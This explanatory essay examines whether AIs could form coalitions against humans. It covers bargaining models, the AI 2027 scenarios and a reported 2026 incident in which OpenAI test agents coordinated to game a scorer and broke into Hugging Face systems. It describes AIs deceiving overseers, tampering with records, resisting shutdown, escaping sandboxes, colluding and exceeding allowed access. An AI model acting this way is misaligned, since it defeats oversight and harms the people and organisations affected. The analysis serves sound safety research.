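Fear of betrayal protects humans less than it seems to. In the first example, the joint plan loses its advantage over acting alone once the chance that the partner will take everything after the victory reaches 50 per cent. But if neither AI trusts the other at all, and both expect to fight over the winnings with even chances, the plan is still worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to each, or 0.2 if the fight destroys half of the prize. The Spanish conquerors of Peru behaved somewhat similarly. Within six years of capturing the Inca emperor, the followers of Pizarro and Almagro were fighting a civil war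 over Cuzco, while Inca resistance continued.

### How could AIs hold each other to a deal?

An AI that is getting stronger has trouble making promises that others can trust. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) takes this point from the theory of war. Nothing would hold the stronger side to its old terms later, so a rival that is losing ground has a reason to strike early. Suppose one of the AIs in the first example improves until it has a 0.5 chance of succeeding alone. Half of the joint plan is still worth only 0.4 to it, so it would rather act alone. A partner that sees this coming might attack early or inform humans. Both AIs would do better if they could bind themselves in advance.

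AIs with different goals might reach agreements they can trust by inspecting each other's workings. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), Ruthenis supposes that AIs far more capable than people will learn to state their own goals precisely. Each could then prove to the others what it wants and what it will do. People could not join such an agreement, because in this scenario they never learned how to read or specify an AI's goals.

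Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights, and there is no reason to think another model could simply do so. Any method that made this possible would also help people, who own the computers and could use it first. AIs that relied on inspecting each other's weights to form a coalition would need better methods than their overseers had, and would have to keep them secret.

Even if AIs could inspect each other perfectly, they might still fail to agree. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, that can make binding, conditional commitments. Alice might commit to demanding everything if she can prove that Bob would eventually give in, and otherwise to accepting no less than half and fighting if they disagree. Each AI can commit before it knows what the other has committed to. If Alice has committed to demanding 50 per cent and Bob to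 demanding 70, neither can back down, and both carry out whatever they planned to do if the talks failed.

Such a failure could be disastrous for people too. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges (2021) treats it as a separate existential risk and argues that aligning the systems would not be enough to remove it.

AIs could also cooperate because they depend on each other. If one controls the chips and another controls the factories, each needs the other, so they don't have to trust each other's promises. This lasts only until one of them can do without the other.

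A more permanent solution would be to build a joint successor and hand power to it. An appendix to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes how two superintelligent AIs might do this. They design a new AI that pursues a compromise between their interests, or that always obeys a treaty, and then replace themselves with it step by step while each side watches the other. Each side gains less by cheating as the replacement proceeds. If one side breaks the agreement when 30 per cent of its infrastructure already runs the new AI, it has to fight both that 30 per cent and all of its opponent's forces. Hiding data centres is also risky, because the new AI will search for them on both sides.

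### Two scenarios in which AIs make a deal

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has written two detailed stories that feature a joint successor. Neither story is a forecast of what will happen. When the group wrote the first, it thought 2027 was the single most likely year for superhuman AI, although its median estimate was later.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is working against it. The Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind, and OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4 rather than to follow the company's rules. Agent-5 gives such good advice that senior officials come to depend on it.

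By early 2028, only DeepCent's AI understands what is going on, because it would do the same if it could. The two AIs have somewhat different goals but agree to support each other against humans. Each convinces its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments let AIs plan new factories and take humans out of military decisions, and by the end of the year the factories are producing a million robots a month.

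In 2029 the two countries make peace and, at their AIs' suggestion, agree to replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want everyone to flourish, but its real goals are a compromise between those of the two misaligned AIs, and it has no rival. For a while people enjoy cures for most diseases and a generous basic income. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of its expansion, Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

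The alliance is less essential to this story than it seems. By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but it holds back because people might still manage to switch it off. The deal silences the only observer able to expose Agent-5, and the supposed Chinese threat gives Agent-5 an excuse to build an army.

The alliance matters more in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In this scenario, OpenBrain is only a month ahead of two American rivals, which later merge, and its AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its real goals, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. At DeepCent, the Chinese AI Deep-1 secretly starts talking to the stolen copies. On its own, each AI would probably end up powerless against the United States, but each would betray the other if it could then seize power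 alone. They therefore merge into one organisation of hundreds of thousands of instances of both, in which neither can win without the other.

In America, the president orders Agent-4 and a rival company's AI, Elara-3, to examine each other. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, which leaves the human experts unsure. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but by then it has copies hidden abroad. It publishes its weights online and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen countries start using it. Some put it in charge of drones and missiles, and it hacks into the weapons of others. Deep-1, upgraded and renamed Deep-2, gains similar influence in China.

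Even then the two AIs estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, and most of that depends on turning humans against each other. Iran bombs an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, but the United States retaliates only against Iran's drones, and the world war the AIs had hoped for doesn't come. They then propose a settlement to Elara-3. Deep-2 will get 50 per cent of space and Agent-4 25 per cent, while Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. The two AIs care little about Earth and leave it to Elara-3.

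Elara-3 would probably win a war, but its side accepts less than its strength would suggest because it wants to avoid mass death and would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything. Mohseni's general explanation is that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and an opponent that can do enough damage can push this below what the side had before they met. Even a peaceful agreement that everyone accepts may then leave the weaker or more cautious party worse off than if the other had never existed.

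Elara-3 reports the talks to the White House. Other governments hear only about an arms-control treaty. To enforce it, they shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for several months, until factories can supply chips that run only a new joint AI, again called Consensus-1. The deal holds. Agent-4 and Deep-2 abandon the Chinese leaders who trusted them and eventually leave for the stars. Elara-3 helps to bring down authoritarian governments, and humanity joins a world government led by the United States. People survive and prosper, but three-quarters of space is permanently out of their reach.

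The scenario's writer, who is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group, thought it also plausible that the deal would collapse into world war. He had the deal hold largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, but wrote that similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. The two stories are not independent evidence for joint successors, because this one borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after other endings ran into problems.

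### Could the AIs really keep such a deal?

A joint successor is useful only if the AIs can give it the goals they agreed on. Gatlen, in *AI-2027 Response*, doubts that they could. A model's values are spread throughout its network, and nobody knows how to transfer them to another system. Gatlen's intuitive guess is that there is about a 90 per cent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to do this with 99 per cent accuracy. The problem would also affect an AI working alone. Agent-4 might deliberately slow down work on its replacement, Agent-5, for fear that Agent-5 would be misaligned with it.

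The weaker partner may also be unable to check what the stronger one has built. If Agent-5 is months ahead, DeepCent's AI would want a larger share to make up for the risk of being tricked, perhaps larger than Agent-5 would accept.

A treaty might be easier to build into a successor than a complete set of values, because a rule about who controls which region of space is much shorter than a full description of those values. But the AIs would still have to ensure that a very capable system obeyed the rule, which is a smaller version of the same alignment problem. In the 2026 scenario, even Agent-4 and Deep-2 are not entirely confident that they have succeeded.

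Gatlen also considers a deal that needs no successor. Suppose that open conflict had a 50 per cent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 per cent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10 per cent chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in control. They could instead hold a lottery that gave Agent-5 an 80 per cent chance of survival and its rival 20 per cent. Both would double their chances without combining their values. However, somebody would have to delete the loser, which would have a strong reason to resist if it still could. Gatlen concludes that problems with trust and enforcement might make any form of cooperation too difficult.

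An AI could also gain more by exposing a stronger AI than by joining it. DeepCent's AI might persuade China to threaten American companies or bomb their data centres, or convince the world to shut both systems down. Ruthenis replies that other AIs can usually offer more than humans can. People might offer an AI a small reward for good behaviour while its rivals offer it a share of the galaxy. People may also be unable to judge an accusation, as in the dispute between Agent-4 and Elara-3. But some accusations are much easier to check. For example, a record of an AI copying itself to an outside server would need little interpretation.

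Ruthenis explains the advantage of the powerful with a story about two colonial nations that visit a tribe. A clever member of the tribe tries to play them off against each other. The nations hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet far more often and understand each other much better. Each soon learns what the other has been offered and makes a better offer, and they end up dividing the tribe's territory between them. The tribe loses because it is absent from most of the negotiations. AIs that think and communicate much faster than people could leave humans out in the same way.

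In a reply to Ruthenis's essay, a reader objected that native peoples' choice of allies did affect what happened to them. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Susquehannock and the Pequot. The comparison also leaves out people's current control over the electricity and computers that AIs run on. The tribe had no such control over the colonists' ships and food. Ruthenis's story fits AIs that have already escaped human control better than a coalition that is still forming under supervision.

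The argument that rational opponents do better to bargain than to fight also applies to humans. A comment on *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment through AI* points out that the argument holds however different the opponents' values are. If AIs make peace with one another for this reason, they also have some reason to make peace with humans, provided humans have something to offer.

### Would rivals strike too early?

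According to the "battle royale" objection, AIs with unlimited ambitions would be too threatened by one another to wait for a good opportunity. If one AI wants to turn the universe into metal paper clips and another prefers plastic ones, each is a mortal threat to the other. Even a new version of the same model is a threat if its goals have changed. Waiting lets an AI get stronger, but it also gives developers time to build more rivals.

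Suppose an AI has a 2 per cent chance of defeating humanity today, and that chance doubles every year. If it succeeds, it must then win a fight among all existing AIs, each with an equal chance of winning. If it is the only AI today and the number of AIs triples every year, after three years it has a 16 per cent chance against humanity but faces 26 rivals, so its overall chance has fallen from 2 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Its best option is to attack immediately, even though it will almost certainly fail. If many AIs reasoned this way, people would see a series of failed attacks and could tighten their control long before one succeeded.

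Forming an alliance is one way for the AIs to avoid this race. If they can agree to divide the universe, a new rival is a possible partner as well as a threat, and each AI can wait without too much risk. The objection is strongest for AIs that want everything and cannot trust any agreement.

It also depends on the AI expecting nothing from peace. If an AI could go on doing something it values, it would give that up for a 2 per cent chance of victory only if victory were at least fifty times as valuable to it. Failed attacks also help people only if people recognise them and respond. A company under pressure from competitors might fix the immediate fault and carry on, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*'s race ending.

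### Can AIs act together without communicating?

Ruthenis also describes how AIs might ally without communicating. For any situation and goal, some choices are better than others, so AIs that keep improving their reasoning should come to reason alike. Each could then predict the others by examining its own thinking. If it decides to conspire and share the gains honestly, it can infer that the others will decide the same. Two suspects who know each other very well might likewise give the police the same alibi without arranging it. People would be left out because they reason differently and cannot predict the AIs. Ruthenis finds this plausible but thinks faster negotiation alone would be enough for an alliance.

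The argument works only if the AIs make the same decision and act on it at the same time, which is a demanding condition. Two AIs may reason equally well and still decide differently because they have different goals, information and strength. Timing is a further problem. In the first example, peace might be worth 0.3 to each AI, while attacking without contacting the other might be worth 0.4 if the other happens to join in and 0.2 if it doesn't. An AI should then attack only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to choose the same moment.

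A simpler reason similar AIs can act alike is correlated misalignment. If a model has learned to hide its mistakes, a million copies of it will do so in every company that uses them, without a plan or any regard for what the other copies are doing. Some apparently cooperative behaviour may have a similar origin. Agents in one study protected other AIs from deletion without being told to, but Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) raises the possibility that they were only imitating the human behaviour in their training data.

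The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* shows how AIs that act alike might still fail to coordinate. OpenBrain's researchers isolate several copies of Agent-4 and ask each the same questions about its research. Each copy separately tells the same simple lie, that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. But when the researchers ask about details, the copies invent contradictory stories, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The episode is fictional, but its logic is sound. Similar minds can easily make the same obvious choice without communicating, but they are less likely to invent the same detailed story because so many versions are possible.

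AIs that deliberately coordinate can do much more than AIs that merely act alike. They can divide up tasks, fix a date, and change the plan if something goes wrong. But they have to find each other and communicate, which people may notice, and any of them can inform on the rest. AIs that merely act alike send no messages to intercept and have no plot to report, so rewarding informers would achieve nothing. They would find it hard to carry out an attack in stages, but they could all fail to raise an alarm at the same time. Cutting communication between AIs would therefore do little against them. It would help more to have their work checked by AIs trained differently enough not to share the same fault.

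## Do today's AI agents work together against their overseers?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to write to one another, and about 700 of them then attacked another company. An agent is an AI model that works on a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a computer. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, divided up work, and sometimes gave up their own chance of success to help the others. The reasoning they wrote out as they worked suggests that they were trying to cheat on a test.

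The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. Their evidence for what the agents "believed" or "wanted" is mostly the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully show what drives a model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed-off environment. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken in the required way, so OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents an impossible task.

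On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for ideas where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Within about four hours, the agents had a method for producing the correct answer to any task in the test.

They could have submitted those answers and passed. But they had read the research paper about the test and expected an automated scorer to check how they had got each answer. OpenAI wasn't running that check. A reader pointed out in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, that the mistake was reasonable because the public version of the test includes the check.

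Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Some thought that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold useful records. When one agent made a breakthrough there on 11 July, hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

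The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
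| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The third row fits the hypothesis that power is useful for almost any goal. Two-thirds of these agents sought resources that were not specific to their task, and many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The figures are rough because the investigators didn't check the classifications in detail.

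The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period under investigation. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI didn't connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July.

### How did the agents organise themselves?

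A leader emerged among the agents without anyone appointing one. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget of computing time. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over the research. The newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others.

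The agents also invented rules as they needed them. An agent could announce that it owned a piece of shared work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. One agent set up a personal mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. Five hours later, when the main board had become too crowded, another agent came up with the same idea, and others copied it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents adopted a way to sign messages so that readers could check who had sent them.

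These rules didn't always work. The group was much better organised than a crowd but less organised than a competent company. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none objected. Another complained, in the investigators' paraphrase, that someone "reckless or malign" had overwritten its work. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

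Even so, it reached some results that a single agent probably couldn't have. For example, an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can never see how that answer is scored. A group can learn about the scoring from one member's submission and use that information in the other members' submissions.

### Why did some agents risk their own tasks?

Experiments of this kind often endangered the agent that carried them out. Some agents acted as recruiters and looked for volunteers with little computing time left. They also approached agents that had already cheated and seen the answer to their own task. The group called these agents "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to disqualify them.

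One poisoned agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds. In its reasoning, the first agent noted that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice." The agent may not have gone through with the experiment, but several other volunteers did end their runs early.

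An agent doesn't need to be very altruistic to act like this. Suppose it thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it would give up 0.01 expected passes and the others would gain 3. It should therefore volunteer if it cares more than 1/300 as much about another agent's success as about its own.

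Not every agent put the group first. The agent that had proposed an important type of experiment prepared to run it on itself, but dropped the experiment minutes before submitting, after estimating that the risk to its own task was above 10 per cent. In their goals, these agents were somewhere between one AI and many. They shared discoveries freely and didn't seem to exploit one another's work, but most still preferred work that would help with their own task, and some hesitated when helping the group could seriously harm that task.

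### Did any of them refuse or raise the alarm?

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One explained why it carried on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

One agent, however, judged the activity malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another wanted to email a real researcher for access to some data and first asked the board for permission. A third vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the second agent obeyed. The third agent had itself found the login details that started the attack and made the breakthrough of 11 July, so it evidently objected to manipulating people but not to breaking into computers.

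No agent told a human, and in about 1,300 transcripts the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority.

This is evidence that AIs will not inform on one another by default. It is weaker evidence that rewarding them for it would fail, because OpenAI had offered no reward and given the agents no obvious person to contact. Companies could easily test whether a reporting channel would help by giving agents a simple way to report misconduct and checking whether they use it.

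The agents put great effort into making their records mislead the automated scorer, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from humans. The clearest examples were misleading descriptions of harmful files sent to Hugging Face. The rarity of these signs is only somewhat reassuring, because people would rely on the same records to find out what the agents had done.

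### How reliable is the investigation?

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, and the investigators could study only 7 to 13 July in any depth. Agents had been using message boards since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigators couldn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had no access to the unreleased research model responsible for about 95 per cent of the activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

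They also had only six days on site and more text than three people could read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose copies had carried out the other 5 per cent of the activity. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the case, suggested that the first copy may have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the submission.

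The investigators found no sign that the model lied to them, and it uncovered a great deal of misconduct by its own copies. But it is a poor source of evidence on whether models conspire, because if they were conspiring, an investigation that relied on one of them could miss it.

One reader in the LessWrong discussion refused to call the report independent, since METR and Redwood need OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents. Another thought the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow. The investigators stand by their findings. They took no payment other than about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI invited them back twice when they said their data was incomplete.

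The figures for scale are the most reliable part of the report, because the investigators had a copy of the message board. When they traced 100 random messages, well over 95 per cent came from agents whose transcripts they held. The findings about motives depend much more on the AI's interpretation. Participation was high among the 1,200 agents on the board, but they were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started, and most of the others may never have come across it.

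### Other agents that found a shared channel

Agents had used message boards before the one in July. OpenAI traces the first to 12 May, when an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own. In late June, staff found a similar board after a security alert but decided the test didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the system offline and replaced it, which erased the messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

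Another group of OpenAI agents used a public German wiki as a message board. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had failed to disclose this.

 

OpenAI agents used a public wiki to swap test answers and discuss ways out of their restricted environment. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, a news report on the case, counts 3,700 different names over six weeks, but one agent could have used several. The software developer Willison says the agents' tasks seem to have had a time limit, so leaving answers for one another saved time.

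The researchers who discovered the wiki posts, one of whom co-wrote *AI 2027*, later added ten more websites to their report. According to Fortune (2026), they think these agents were a separate group from the Hugging Face attackers because the agents already had permission to use the web. Volunteers then joined the search. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) counted at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Most of the finds are just a handful of posts, and much of the activity is unconfirmed. By early September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

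Agents from another developer have done something similar on a smaller scale. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute ran 122 times in July with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, so this was probably mostly copies of one model helping each other.

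In some of the British runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. Impossible tasks therefore seem to encourage this behaviour, as they did at OpenAI. But they can't fully explain it, because AISI also saw it in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

### Were these agents allies or copies?

The agents in the Hugging Face attack had almost no reason to compete. Nearly all were copies of one model, all came from one company, and they faced the same kind of test. One agent's success didn't hurt the others, so they never had to divide the gains or fear that a partner would take everything afterwards. Those two problems are the main obstacles to an alliance between AIs with different goals, so the attack doesn't show whether such AIs could overcome them. It is much better evidence that copies of a model can come to act as one AI, even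 when their developer tries to keep them apart.

Two models took part, which is a small step towards a coalition. But GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model had the same developer and were trying to get the same thing from the scorer. A more informative experiment would give models from different companies conflicting goals, a shared communication channel and an easy way to report each other. If they still worked together against the people running the test, the case for expecting AI coalitions would be much stronger.

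Training may also have taught the agents to look for one another. OpenAI says the research model went through part of its training while the earlier message board existed, and a researcher at the company told Wijk and colleagues that agents had learned to collaborate in some settings. Willison suggests a similar explanation for the German wiki. If agents that used the site scored better, training could have built knowledge of it into the model, and later copies would have started with that knowledge. This would be correlated misalignment, since each copy would have the same bad habit before receiving any messages.

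If so, closing one channel won't achieve much, as the new board of 8 July suggests. Developers would also have to stop rewarding the habit in training. These agents did at least leave tens of thousands of messages that people could read.

### A warning, or a genie?

Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that she had expected only a few agents to escape separately to steal answers. The cheating known six months earlier typically involved a single agent altering a test or finding an answer file. Compared with that, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

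Cotra is describing how far the agents' behaviour has moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not estimating a probability. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, and that they will probably be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. Such a group could recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control over how it builds AI. She thinks the group might then gain hard power through governments and armies that depend on the company's systems. She also fears that there won't be another warning this clear, because the agents of July made little effort to hide from people and could have done much more to avoid notice.

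Cotra's argument is stronger on capability than on motive. The agents have already organised hundreds of members, passed work on when one of them stopped, and pursued a project for days. But a group that wants to pass a test has no obvious use for a company afterwards, so to make the next jump, the agents would also need a goal that lasts beyond the task.

Some people object to calling such agents "rogue". A reader of Cotra's post suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for that. The security expert Schneier (2026) made a similar point about the British case in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. After reading the prompt, he concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them, and compared them to a genie that grants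 a wish in a way nobody wanted.

The comparison fits the British test, where nobody had told the agents not to manipulate people or misuse the internet. It fits the attack on Hugging Face less well, because those agents were told to use only the intended flaw, and many wrote that an action was out of bounds before taking it. Calling them "rogue" is misleading if it suggests that they had ambitions of their own, but they were not just taking their orders too literally.

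## Could AIs overpower governments and armies?

In both the single-AI and coalition scenarios, AIs take control against people's will, so they would face the same armies and at some point need hard power. An AI that is better than people at hacking, research or persuasion may be able to get that power, but those skills alone do not stop an army.

### Damage, survival and rule

People who argue about whether AIs could "overpower" humanity often have different thresholds in mind. The lowest is causing great damage, for example by disrupting banks or power grids. Resisting shutdown is harder, because the AI must keep running for months or years while governments that know about it try to stop it. Governing a territory is harder still, since it means deciding every day who gets electricity, what the factories make and what happens to people who disobey.

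An attacker can do great damage without coming any closer to governing. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed again in the war on Iran, even with the help of AI. AI could also contribute to a disaster without seeking power. Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the technology world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one flaring up between nuclear powers. Such a war could kill millions of people without putting any AI in power.

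The three scenarios need different amounts of force:

| Threshold | Single AI | AI coalition | Many AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing great damage | Useful as a threat, but not enough | Useful as a threat, but not enough | Not needed |
| Resisting shutdown | Needed against all governments and rival AIs | Needed, but members can shelter one another | No force needed if people can't afford to switch the AIs off |
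| Governing territory | Needed wherever opponents could recover | Needed, but members can divide the work | No force needed if AIs already run the institutions |

An AI that killed everyone would not need to govern anyone, but it would have to mine ore, generate electricity and repair chip factories without human workers. Ruling through people would be easier at first. If an AI secretly controlled the advice a president received and the messages the president sent, police officers and civil servants might follow its orders, believing they came from the president.

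### Could a swarm of agents take over the internet?

The best-known recent warning is mainly about damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He reasoned from the attack on Hugging Face, imagining agents that were no more misaligned than the ones in that attack but much more capable.

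Damage on this scale is plausible. In 2024, a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, without any attack (ABC News, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, 2026). Still, $500 billion is less than half a per cent of the world's annual output. A loss of that size would be a disaster, but governments would continue to function.

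A botnet that people couldn't remove would also help an AI resist shutdown. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technological risks, told ABC News that an AI could run on rented computers outside its developer's control. The people paying for the computers might not know the AI was there. However, although an ordinary home computer can flood a website with traffic, it can't run a leading AI model, so a billion hijacked devices would not give the AI a billion copies of itself. Those copies need specialised data centres, whose owners can switch off the machines once they know what is running there.

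Some security experts think the warning draws too much from the July attack. Vishal Misra of Columbia University blames extremely lax security, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne calls the attack a case of negligence. If they are right, competent precautions would have prevented it. This is reassuring about well-guarded systems, but a great many systems on the internet are badly guarded.

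Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, though it doesn't show that his forecast is wrong. The forecast is a judgement about capabilities, with no published calculation to support it.

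### An army of copies

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could defeat humanity even if none of them was cleverer than a person. His essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He assumed that training the first AI able to do any remote job would take 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run the model for

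10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds,

or about 300 million years. Spread over a single year, this is enough for 300 million copies. That would be over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one.

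Karnofsky was imagining a model built around 2036, and the largest models of 2025 were trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power he assumed. If a model trained with 10<sup>27</sup> operations could do any remote job, and needed as much computing power to run as he assumed, the same calculation would give only about 300,000 copies. Models also now reason at length before they answer, so each task takes more computing power. If each copy needed ten times as much to run, there would be about 30,000 copies.

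But AI companies now have far more computing power than one training run uses, because they also have to serve their customers. In an essay that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on, Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center" with a population of 50 million. That is a sixth of Karnofsky's figure but still about 25 times the number of American troops, and each member would be more capable than a typical person. The argument therefore still holds with the smaller figure, although the size of the population is very uncertain.

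It is less clear what such a population could do without bodies. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. They could recruit human allies, make money and operate machines remotely. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, likewise expects powerful AI to order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, which would give it roughly the reach of a manager who works from home.

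The comparison leaves out the important difference that the AIs' computers and power stations are on our planet, not on one they own. Karnofsky accepts that people could attack most of the servers, so the AIs would first need property safe from shutdown. He thinks they could get it through human allies or by deceiving the companies that ran them, and then become strong enough that governments hesitated to attack them, as they do with many small countries today. At that point the AIs would have resisted shutdown, but people would still govern everywhere else.

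Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs all coordinate against humanity. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) expects people to have comparably powerful AIs on their side. If half of the copies worked for humans, the other half could not win through numbers alone.

### Taking over through dependence

AIs might not need to defeat an army that already relied on them. If agents secretly controlled an AI company, as Cotra fears in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, they could also control the systems that governments and armies bought from it.

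Governments would have strong reasons to buy such systems. In an earlier essay, Cotra compares AI to cars, which the police need once criminals have them. If AI can find software flaws, commit fraud and guide drones faster than people can respond, only other AI can keep up. Eventually every military would depend on AI to protect it from the others. She adds that if both sides' AIs were misaligned, they might make a deal with each other, as in *AI 2027*.

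Dependence is more dangerous if one company is far ahead. The government might then have no other AI good enough to check the leading company's AI, and would have to rely on that same AI to guard against itself. The company's AIs might be a threat even if it sold the military nothing. Cotra finds it plausible that a huge private workforce of superintelligent AIs could quickly develop weapons that threatened the US military.

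Autonomous weapons would turn this dependence into military power. In the most common version of the argument, which Steckler (2026) describes and then criticises in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, the military builds AI-enabled drones and other systems, hands over control, and loses them to a misaligned AI. A 2026 LessWrong post makes the claim in its title, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*. The same weapons would be useful to human plotters, since robots, unlike soldiers, would obey whoever controlled their software. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats military AI as one path to a coup.

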